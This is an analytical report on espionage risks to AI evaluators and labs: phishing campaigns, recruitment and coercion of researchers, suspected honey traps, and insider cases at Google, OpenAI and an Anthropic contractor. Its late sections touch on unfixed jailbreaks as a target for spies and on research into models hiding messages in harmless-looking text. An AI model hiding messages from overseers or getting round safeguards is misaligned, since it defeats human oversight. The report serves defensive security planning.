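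Hackers working for Russian intelligence posed as colleagues who wanted comments on a paper. They attached a blurred PDF that led to a fake login page when clicked. They stole logins, as well as correspondence to use in disinformation campaigns. The university attributes both sets of attacks to states but does not give a level of confidence or say how many scholars the attackers deceived. The Iranian group chose people for their knowledge of the Middle East, so its campaign is evidence that the approach works on academics in general, but not that Iran is interested in AI evaluation.

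### A two-year break-in at research institutions

Engler was able to become suspicious of a phishing email, but users had no such chance in a campaign that Google's Threat Intelligence Group made public in June 2026. Google attributes it to a China-linked group it calls UNC6508, which broke into North American research institutions through REDCap, web software that medical researchers use for databases and surveys. The earliest known break-in was in September 2023, and the hackers stayed active until at least November 2025.

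Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026) reports that Google could not establish how the hackers first got in, though it saw them probing outdated versions of REDCap. Three months later they altered REDCap's files so that the genuine login page kept a copy of every username and password typed into it. They also made the software insert their code into each new version, so upgrading did not remove it.

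More than a year after the break-in, the hackers used stolen logins to reach an administrator's account and created an email rule named "Patroit", evidently a misspelling. The rule forwarded any message containing chosen keywords to a Gmail account they controlled. Email administrators also use such rules legitimately, and the hackers needed no further malware to read the forwarded messages.

The hackers were after AI research, but it probably wasn't their main target. The title of Google's report (given in full in Malpedia's *UNC6508*) lists artificial intelligence first among the kinds of research the group pursued. But *PRC-linked spies hid inside medical and military networks* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Luke McNamara, a senior Google analyst, calling defence-related terms "a significant bulk" of the keywords. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities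 for a year, Google says* (2026) mentions defence intelligence and military strategy in the Indo-Pacific. Patrick Whitsell, a Google security engineer, gave Cybersecurity Dive autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles as examples of the advanced technology the hackers sought. They seem to have cared about AI mostly for its military uses, and the analysts mentioned no search for model weights or safety tests.

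Google has "high confidence" that UNC6508 was responsible, according to *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks* (Paganini, 2026). Google based this on shared infrastructure, repeated use of the same custom malware, and the choice of targets. This is good evidence that one group carried out the separate break-ins, but weaker evidence of who gives it orders. The keywords offer a further clue, since they included chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025.

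This is the most serious known success among these campaigns because the hackers stole both logins and email. Google confirmed victims in the United States and Canada, including academic medical centres and military health institutions, but would not say how many. In CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*, Whitsell says the known victims are probably a fraction of the total.

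### Why researchers are easy to reach

Spies can usually find a researcher's email address easily. Papers often include it, and Proofpoint noted that nearly all the addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be public. Researchers also publish enough about their work for a stranger to write a plausible first message.

Researchers also routinely get requests from strangers to review a draft, share code, join a committee or send a copy of a paper, and ignoring these would make them worse at their jobs. False requests are hard to spot because they look like most of the real ones. RSOC argues that academic culture encourages open sharing, and therefore advises universities to train researchers as well as IT staff.

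Personal accounts and devices add to the problem because an employer's security team may be unable to protect someone who reads a work message on a private laptop or continues a work conversation from a private address. Emailing personal addresses, as SweetSpecter did, would have made sense against a company with well-defended corporate inboxes. It is not publicly known how many evaluators mix work and private accounts.

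Much of this probably applies to evaluators, who deal with several labs and with other researchers, so an email about a new model or a joint project would not seem strange. Lab researchers hear from strangers too, so the more important difference would be how well each organisation detects and blocks such emails. OpenAI's filters stopped the messages to its corporate inboxes, and a contact elsewhere noticed them. A small organisation might have neither such filters nor such a contact.

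### Have state hackers attacked evaluators?

The public accounts of these campaigns do not name an outside evaluator as a target. The closest direct evidence is the campaign METR disclosed, which METR did not attribute to a state.

The lack of public reports of attacks on AI evaluators is weak evidence that none have happened. Security companies often withhold victims' names, as Proofpoint did with TA419. Victims may also not know they have been attacked. UNC6508 went unnoticed for more than a year at institutions with far more staff than METR, and even OpenAI needed an outside tip to learn that it had been targeted. An evaluator that discovered an attack might keep quiet for fear that labs would withdraw its access.

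How much we can infer from a lack of publicly known attacks depends on how often such attacks become public. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state attacked an evaluator last year, and a 20% chance that such an attack would become public, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 44%. If 80% of attacks became public, it should fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the secrecy around the known campaigns suggests that 20% is more realistic than 80%. METR's decision to publish is a reason to raise the rate somewhat for attacks that an evaluator notices, but not for attacks that nobody detects.

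### What vetting cannot stop

Personnel vetting would have done little to stop any of these campaigns, because none of them depended on a disloyal employee. TA419 only needed targets who were busy and polite, and attackers can use a stolen session cookie even if its owner has a clean record.

Training can help people notice a false invitation, but it would not have helped the REDCap users, who typed their passwords into the correct page. One-time codes can also be stolen, and TA419's page was built to capture them along with the password. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key tied to the real website's address. A false site at another address can't use the key, even if the person believes the site is real. Google's advice after UNC6508 included two-step verification for administrators, which makes a stolen password less useful on its own.

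Neither measure stops a person from sending a file to someone posing as a colleague, since the sender is using their own account normally. RSOC recommends confirming unexpected requests another way, such as by phone or in person. For an evaluator, that would mean calling a known contact at the lab before sending test results to an unfamiliar address.

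## How do intelligence services recruit or pressure researchers?

Intelligence services still spend months cultivating people because someone who agrees to help can supply secrets for years and explain what they mean, whereas a stolen password stops working when its owner changes it. Court cases show in some detail how services have cultivated students, academics and engineers. These people worked at universities, aerospace companies and government departments, so applying the cases to outside evaluators requires inference.

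### From the first message to a regular source

An intelligence service first has to identify people to approach. In 2015 Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student of electrical engineering in Chicago, paid American background-check companies for reports on eight people. He sent the reports to an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, in a file labelled as exam questions. The eight had moved to the United States from China or Taiwan, and most worked for defence contractors or had recently retired from them. A jury convicted Ji in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

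The first contact tends to look innocent. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 about politics in Southeast Asia. Afterwards, people who said they worked for Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. Yeo admitted in a Washington court in 2020 that he had come to understand that they worked for Chinese intelligence, and that he had begun to look for sources for them. He advertised jobs at a fake consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances.

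Early tasks can be almost harmless. Ilnur Nagaev, a Russian doctoral researcher at the University of Augsburg in Germany, began meeting an official from Russia's consulate in Munich in 2019. The official worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nagaev gave him information about aerospace research, including Europe's Ariane rockets, and received €2,500 in all. His defence argued that the information was public, but a Munich court convicted him in 2022 and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. An intelligence service that pays for public information may be doing so mainly to get a researcher used to being paid.

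The requests then become more specific. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes aircraft engines, accepted an invitation to speak at a university in Nanjing. His hosts paid his travel costs and $3,500. One of them was Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who claimed to work for a provincial science association. In January 2018 Xu asked the engineer for design information, and in February for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. Xu then arranged a meeting in Europe, where Belgian police arrested him that April. In 2022 a US judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The FBI had been guiding the engineer's replies for months, so the case is good evidence of what Xu wanted but not of how much an engineer acting alone would have handed over.

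An intelligence service controls a source once the source can no longer easily stop. Yeo paid a US Army officer at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, without saying who the real client was. In November 2019 he flew back to the United States to reveal the client and recruit the officer as a long-term source. The money already paid would have made it awkward for the officer to refuse or to report the request, but US agents arrested Yeo when he landed, before he could ask.

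Some sources spy out of political conviction rather than for money. Ana Montes was a part-time graduate student in Washington in 1984 when a fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence. She objected to US policy in Central America and accepted little money beyond expenses. The next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied for Cuba until her arrest in 2001. Cuba recruited her before she had the access that made her valuable, and a background check for debt problems or a sudden rise in income would have found nothing.

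### Official warnings

MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned about LinkedIn for years. Its director general, Ken McCallum, said in October 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites. He did not say how many of them went on to help the agents.

In February 2026 McCallum and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre briefed the leaders of more than 70 universities on how Chinese agents use LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit academic staff and students, according to The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. The government also announced £3 million of measures, including a secure portal where university leaders can report suspicious approaches. MI5 had warned MPs, peers and parliamentary staff in November 2025 about Chinese spies posing as headhunters.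 Newsbomb's *Συναγερμός σε Βρετανία* ("Alarm in Britain") reports that in June 2026 MI5 and its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners warned that Chinese military intelligence was using professional networks and job sites.

On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued its first public "espionage alert". LondonLovesBusiness' *British spies warns academics after Chinese intelligence plot uncovered* reports that MI5 identified the China General Technology Research Institute as a front with strong links to the MSS. More than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to projects that the MSS funded through the institute. Outlook India's *MI5 Warns UK Academics Over China Research Institute Linked To Espionage* lists AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary text or images) among the projects' subjects.

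MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. They may have thought they were helping Chinese colleagues with ordinary research, and some may never have known who was paying. If so, the MSS got useful work from them without recruiting anyone. MI5 told universities to review their links with CGTRI urgently (Times Higher Education, *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities*, 2026). It also advised academics to trace the ultimate source of a project's money.

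The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit an offence by materially helping a foreign intelligence service's UK-related activities if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so. Academics will find it harder to plead ignorance now that MI5 has named the institute. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) therefore treats the publication of the link as the main news. China dismissed the allegation as "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026). Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind MI5's claim about the funding.

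The FBI told universities in *China: The Risk to Academia* (2019) that foreign governments may use students, visiting scholars and joint projects to collect research, but stressed that most international scholars pose no threat. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former government employees about fake consultancies, headhunters and think tanks. The warning signs it listed included flattery, urgency and pay too high for the work. That advice could matter to evaluators that hire people from government.

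The most useful recent US figure comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at contractors that handle classified work. In fiscal year 2025 it identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners sought sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, about 7% more than the year before. Key4biz reported the figure in *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* ("Honey traps in Silicon Valley are a problem for Google too"). The count excludes evaluators without a clearance, and the 7% rise could come from better reporting.

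In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology and that AI labs were becoming a target (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). William Hannas of Georgetown University said one reason is that spies in Silicon Valley can see innovations at their earliest stages (Winton and Jarvie, *China’s spy network in the Golden State*). Pre-release access lets an evaluator's staff see a small part of this early work too.

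### Suspected honey traps

A honey trap is a romantic or sexual relationship that someone starts in order to get secrets or leverage. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s A.I. Giants Have Become Prize Targets for Spies* (2 December 2026) contains the best-known claims about honey traps at AI labs. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the newspaper examined court records, interviewed more than 20 people, including tech company staff, security specialists and former law enforcement personnel, and found that the threat came from Russia, Gulf states and rival companies as well as China.

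One of the people interviewed was an engineer in Google's AI division. A woman had started talking to him at a gym in New York earlier in the year. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and liked climbing, as he did. He turned down her dinner invitation, but met her again near his hotel the next day. He reported the coincidences to Google's security team, which later told him that she was very probably a spy, according to Key4biz.

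The story is plausible, since anyone could learn a researcher's home town and hobbies from social media. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Sex and secrets* (2026), Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence at Harvard, wants evidence of who was directing whom, what access the spy gained and what information changed hands. In the gym case, the engineer gave nothing away, and the published account does not name a government that sent the woman. Google's security team may have had more evidence.

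A member of that team also told the New York Times that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in the past year, and that many had targeted staff in the AI division. This is one employee's estimate of suspected cases, and it would fit a rise from six reports to eleven or from 200 to 390. Google also gave its staff new warnings that year, and people who have just heard about honey traps are more likely to report an odd conversation. The number of approaches may well have risen, but we can't tell by how much from this estimate.

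Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised staff in 2026 to be careful when talking to strangers at industry events and to avoid drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed whether to stop sending single men to conferences abroad. That would be a crude precaution, because an affair would make a married employee easier to blackmail than a single one.

OpenAI's training covers approaches through friendship as well as romance. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, which summarises a report by the Wall Street Journal, describes a scenario in which a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. They talk about their children, and the stranger gradually turns the conversation to the employee's work. OpenAI also tells staff not to wear clothes with the company's logo in public, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after meetings. In the same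 month, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly recording meetings, though prosecutors said they had no evidence that he worked for a foreign government.

Secrets have been lost through romance. A retired US Army officer who worked as a contractor in Hawaii went to prison in 2014 for emailing defence secrets to a 27-year-old Chinese woman after a relationship of almost two years. Kuo's *In Chinese spy operations, romance can be long game* quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a retired American intelligence officer, who thinks China stands out for the time it invests, sometimes through marriage. A relationship that lasts for years would outlast any one model test, so it would suit a service that expected its target to keep working in AI.

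Other evidence is much weaker. TechSpot's *Seduction is the new spyware*, which repeats claims from The Times of London, quotes a former counterintelligence officer who calls spies who marry their targets "so prevalent" but gives no numbers. The security consultant James Mulvenon mentions many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. Romance fraudsters send similar requests, so these are poor evidence of state espionage unless something else connects them to a government.

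Even prosecutors can misjudge suspected honey traps. *Sex, secrets and spies* (Scribner, 2026) includes Maria Butina, a Russian graduate student in Washington, in its history of such cases. She pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to act as an unregistered Russian agent. Prosecutors had also accused her of offering sex in exchange for a job, but they withdrew the claim after admitting that they had misunderstood joking text messages.

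The most prominent allegation of 2026 is also unproven. Jensen Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November after acknowledging an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies that she is, and Kuo notes that the officials have not provided evidence. Huang has told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that company secrets had reached China.

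Walton also points out that failed approaches rarely become public, and that starting an affair is much easier than running a dependable source. Former FBI official Austin Berglas thinks the known AI cases are a small fraction of the total, and Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, says he is 90% certain that spies are already inside the big labs. Neither opinion comes with published evidence that others could use to make their own estimate.

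*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence agencies. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens* ("The AI giants are fighting over unexpected skills") gives figures from the analytics company Revelio Labs for hiring in counterintelligence and related roles. Anthropic's figure rose from nine in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, and OpenAI's rose from nine in 2025 to 22. For comparison, METR's website lists 32 technical and operations staff.

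### The Stanford investigation

In May 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, claimed that the Chinese Communist Party was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at Stanford University. Its main example was a man who called himself Charles Chen and posed as a Stanford student on social media. He wrote to several people, including a student who researched China. He offered to pay for her to visit Beijing, suggested a stay short enough to need no visa, and pressed her to move the conversation to WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Stanford had no record of him as a student. Experts the newspaper consulted thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

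Chen's behaviour fits the early steps of a recruitment, and the messages are better evidence than a general warning. But the newspaper did not establish who he was or show that he obtained any research. His case supports the claim that someone was approaching Stanford students under a false identity. It is much weaker evidence of a widespread campaign, for which the newspaper relied heavily on unnamed students, staff and China specialists. They had good reason to stay anonymous if they feared reprisals, but readers cannot tell how many had first-hand knowledge or whether they were repeating the same stories.

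The newspaper also claimed that some Chinese students had handlers who expected them to report on work at Stanford. If that is true, some of those students may have had little choice about reporting.

### Pressure and threats

A state can coerce someone who wants neither its money nor its approval by threatening something that person cares about. Amnesty International's *On My Campus, I Am Afraid* (2024) drew on interviews with 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America. Nearly a third said that Chinese officials had harassed their families to stop the students from criticising the government. Many also believed they were being watched at protests or online. The sample was small and included people involved in activism, so the proportion would not hold for Chinese students in general. The interviews are not evidence that officials also demanded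 research secrets, but they do suggest that Chinese officials can identify the family of a student abroad and are willing to use them as leverage.

Scholarships can create a similar hold. The Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported in 2023 that some Chinese doctoral students in Sweden had signed contracts with the state-run China Scholarship Council that required loyalty to the government. Relatives acted as guarantors and could owe money if a student broke the terms. Few of these students will ever hear from an intelligence officer, but a student who did would already know that their family could lose money.

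Visiting home can also expose a researcher to pressure from the authorities there. In July 2025 the US government confirmed that China had prevented an employee of the US patent office from leaving after a private trip. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs in China to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets there. *The Information* reported the next month that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had been required to hand in their passports. The restrictions on specialists in China protect the country's own secrets and aren't evidence of pressure on foreign evaluators, but they show how closely the state follows people with AI expertise.

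People who worry about Chinese coercion often cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Some Western officials read this as a duty to spy on request, wherever the citizen lives. Lawyers acting for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued that the law did not let the state force the company to build backdoors into its equipment, and did not apply to subsidiaries abroad. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, has also criticised the broad reading. He points to another article that requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights, and to the lack of detail about what cooperation means.

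The law scholar Donald Clarke has pointed out that the wording of Article 7 matters less than whether a person can refuse, which seems the most important point for evaluators. Chinese courts are not independent of the Party, so an engineer in Shanghai could not count on a judge to uphold a narrow reading of the article. An engineer in London could ignore it unless the state could reach the engineer's relatives or property, and in that case officials could apply pressure without using the article. Article 7 is therefore a poor guide to which individuals are at risk. Whether nationality should play any part in vetting is a separate question.

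Other states also threaten people. Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, has said that he refused a request from Iranian intelligence to gather information in Europe. Iran arrested him during an academic visit in 2016, and a court sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. Outsiders cannot confirm the request, but other Iranian researchers abroad would have good reason to take his account seriously. In October 2026 US authorities arrested a man on suspicion of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, a data company that supports Ukraine. Key4biz reports that investigators think he was acting for the Russian government. The alleged purpose was to frighten the company's staff, and there is no sign that he wanted information from the employee.

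### The same methods against ten evaluators

Everything that follows about a ten-person evaluation team is inference, because no public account describes such an operation.

A recruiter who wanted an unfixed jailbreak could start with an evaluation team's published papers, which name the people who attack safeguards. The first message might come from a small foundation offering one of them $800 for a two-page opinion on a grant proposal. The next proposal might be close to the evaluator's own work, and the foundation might ask which kinds of attack still succeed against recent models. An honest answer could break a confidentiality agreement, even though the recruiter had never mentioned a government or asked for a file.

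Because the team is small, approaching many of its members would be risky. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of accepting such a job and a 30% chance of mentioning the offer to a colleague who finds it suspicious. If the recruiter wrote to all ten, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 40%, but the chance that a colleague would become suspicious would be about 97%. Writing to only two would cut these chances to about 10% and 51%. The numbers are invented and assume that people react independently, but they suggest that a careful service would pick one person and take its time, and that a habit of casually mentioning odd offers to colleagues would protect a small team quite well.

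A romantic approach would take longer and might be harder for colleagues to recognise. Colleagues would probably hear about a new partner, but few people would tell a friend that the relationship looked like espionage, and a team of ten is unlikely to have anyone whose job is to ask about it. The Google engineer could take his suspicions to a security team that had seen other cases, whereas an evaluator might have to ask the lab for help.

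Hidden funding of the kind MI5 described could reach an evaluator's team through a joint paper. The evaluator might check its own donors carefully and still not know who was paying a co-author's university. For example, some AI safety researchers study steganography because a model might hide messages in harmless-looking text, and the same work could interest an intelligence service. The service would benefit from the team's expertise, but it wouldn't get the team's confidential test results unless someone shared those too.

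An intelligence service would need only one member of an evaluation team with a relative it could threaten. Officials could ask for something small, such as the date of the next test, and the evaluator might comply in the hope that the demands would end there. An evaluator who expected to lose their job for reporting the threat would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The team could reduce that fear by promising in advance that staff who report threats will keep their jobs, even if they have to be moved off sensitive work for a time.

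## What do the known cases of insider theft and contractor access show?

Most people known to have misused access to an AI company's secrets seem to have acted for their own reasons, without orders from a government. The clearest exceptions are North Korean workers hired under false names, whose government mainly wanted their wages. The cases are therefore better evidence of how insiders get material out and how employers catch them than of how often intelligence services succeed.

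### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's data centres for training AI models, which gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and the systems that link thousands of them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying those documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022.

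Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. According to The Wire China, a Google security specialist testified that pasting removed the authors' names and folder details that the company's monitoring software relied on. That software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding eventually uploaded more than 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets. These concerned chips, networking and data-centre software rather than model weights.

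Google first became suspicious in December 2023, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. Some contained information about employees, so Google suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator spoke to him by video while Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and noticed how dark the room was. After Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, the investigator closed the case.

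In fact Ding was running his own start-up in China. He had left his badge with an intern in California, who swiped it at the office door so that he seemed to be at work. Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, but they did not. Three weeks after the call, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour and found the earlier uploads in its logs. The FBI searched his home the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

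The indictment describes Google's guards, badges, logs and security training, and the confidentiality agreement that Ding signed, but does not mention a background check. Google may well have done one, but it would have had little to find. Ding had worked for two established chip-design firms, and according to the trial evidence, a recruiter in China first contacted him in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. The US government also made him a permanent resident in 2021, a process that includes checks for criminal records and security concerns, though much lighter ones than for a security clearance.

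The investigator who called Ding in December 2023 relied on Ding's own answers, and Ding lied. A search for his name in Chinese might have turned up a profile of him that the start-up incubator behind the Beijing conference had published two weeks before the call, the day after his talk.

The incubator seems to have been just as trusting. When it asked Ding for professional references, prosecutors say, he gave an email address he had created in the name of a Google vice-president. An intern at the incubator wrote to that address to ask for a call and received a reply agreeing to one. The next day, Ding downloaded a program that disguises a speaker's voice. It is not clear whether the call took place. An evaluator that checks references could avoid this trick by finding the referee's contact details itself.

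In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria later sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison.

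The dates help to explain the judge's decision. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* stresses that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build its computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, after the thefts at issue had ended in April. In a passage quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria limited his finding to what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023.

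The United States nevertheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they don't undo the judge's ruling. Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

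Ding's lawyers said that he had taken notes to help his career and had never used, sold or passed on the files. They also argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), "Former Google engineer sentenced for stealing trade secrets"). The jury rejected the defence. If the lawyers were right about contractor access, some Google contractors could read far more valuable material than a typical outside evaluator can.

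Ding is best described as a self-motivated insider. A recruiter contacted him and put him in touch with six Chinese companies, and he made his first uploads in the same month he spoke to the chairman of a start-up called Rongshu. That August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that his knowledge would not be once he left his job. He was wrong if his knowledge included trade secrets. An evaluator who changes employers could easily make the same mistake about a jailbreak learned in the old job.

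### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room that he had no permission to enter. He has pleaded not guilty. He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with acting for a foreign state.

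The device was found on 30 September 2026, about two days after it was installed. According to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), it was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no security camera, but other cameras had filmed Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times that month. OpenAI added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him coming in and looking behind the television. OpenAI staff then opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar device. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

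OpenAI called the device "sophisticated" and mentioned its encryption. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies it as a thumb-sized development board from a Chinese manufacturer. Anyone can buy such a board, and encryption is common in cheap electronics, so the hardware is not evidence of government involvement.

It is not yet clear how much information Alfozan obtained, if any. Prosecutors told the court in November that they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices and that dozens were of OpenAI meetings. They also said his computer held trade-secret material. A week earlier, they had said they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, committed espionage or acted as a foreign agent, according to the Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Both statements could be true,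 because an engineer may be allowed to keep some of an employer's secrets on a computer. OpenAI said in October that it had no sign he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

The argument that a foreign state may have been involved rests on Alfozan's contacts. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged him on WhatsApp to return to Riyadh and join an AI project. According to Mint (2026), Alfozan was willing but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond after his arrest. In a court filing, prosecutors said he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both (AFP,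 *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026).

Alfozan's lawyers gave ordinary explanations for much of this. They said his wife had to leave the country under immigration rules, and the Saudi officer who booked her flight was a relative by marriage. Alfozan was about to start parental leave and had an interview for US citizenship in November. The messages are evidence that a powerful person wanted to hire him, which is unsurprising given Saudi Arabia's heavy spending on AI. They don't establish that anyone in Riyadh knew about a recording device.

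Prosecutors also cited an earlier Saudi case. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform. A second employee accused of helping them, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The case supports the claim that Saudi officials have used insiders at a technology company, but it is not evidence against Alfozan, and the officials were not seeking technology.

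On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan. In November he allowed the release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." By early December prosecutors were asking for Alfozan's return to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer says his client has followed all the conditions (Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026)). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

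OpenAI has not said publicly what checks it made before hiring Alfozan. His record would have looked good to most employers, as he had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, and permanent US residency since 2020. A rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts, like the one in the SL5 Task Force's draft, might have alerted OpenAI to the messages from Riyadh, but the company would have learned only that he had a tempting job offer.

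If the allegations are true, the method required little technical access but did require someone who could walk around the building without attracting attention. An embedded evaluator could often do that too. Searching meeting rooms for devices would protect a lab in either case.

### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

The case closest to outside evaluation began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but had given it to about 50 organisations to help them secure their systems. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private online group that looks for information about unreleased models began using it.

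Bloomberg first reported the unauthorized access two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, says the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. It says the group also used details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models, to work out where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) puts more emphasis on the group's guess at the model's web address, based on how Anthropic had named others. The two accounts are consistent if the group used the member's login to enter the system and the guess to find the model inside it.

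It is unclear whether this breach happened at an outside evaluator. SiliconANGLE says the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Anthropic's public statement don't mention that role, and the statement refers only to "one of our third-party vendor environments". Even if SiliconANGLE is right, evaluating a model could mean rating its answers to help train it rather than testing its dangerous capabilities. It is safer to count this as a contractor case that may also be an evaluator case.

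The group gained use of a restricted model, but none of these reports says it obtained the weights. Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly, though not for cyberattacks, reportedly to avoid detection. The source said the group also had access to other unreleased models. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

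The group revealed its access by showing screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Anthropic then said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, which suggests it had not already detected the group, although a company might not reveal that it had. Two weeks of undetected use would give an intelligence service plenty of time to try a new model on a few difficult targets.

There is no public information about how the contractor vetted its staff. A check for criminal convictions or debts would probably not have flagged membership in an online group of AI enthusiasts, which is legal and might even have helped the applicant in a job interview. A technical limit looks more promising. If Anthropic or the vendor had restricted each account to the models its owner was supposed to use, knowing the address of Mythos would not have been enough to open it.

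The reports don't suggest that a state was involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive at another company, who said that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. That is a guess, because the group's success is good evidence that the route was easy but not that anyone else took it. Lindner also estimated that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the organisations that received it, so a single known case of misuse is weak evidence about how trustworthy contractors are in general.

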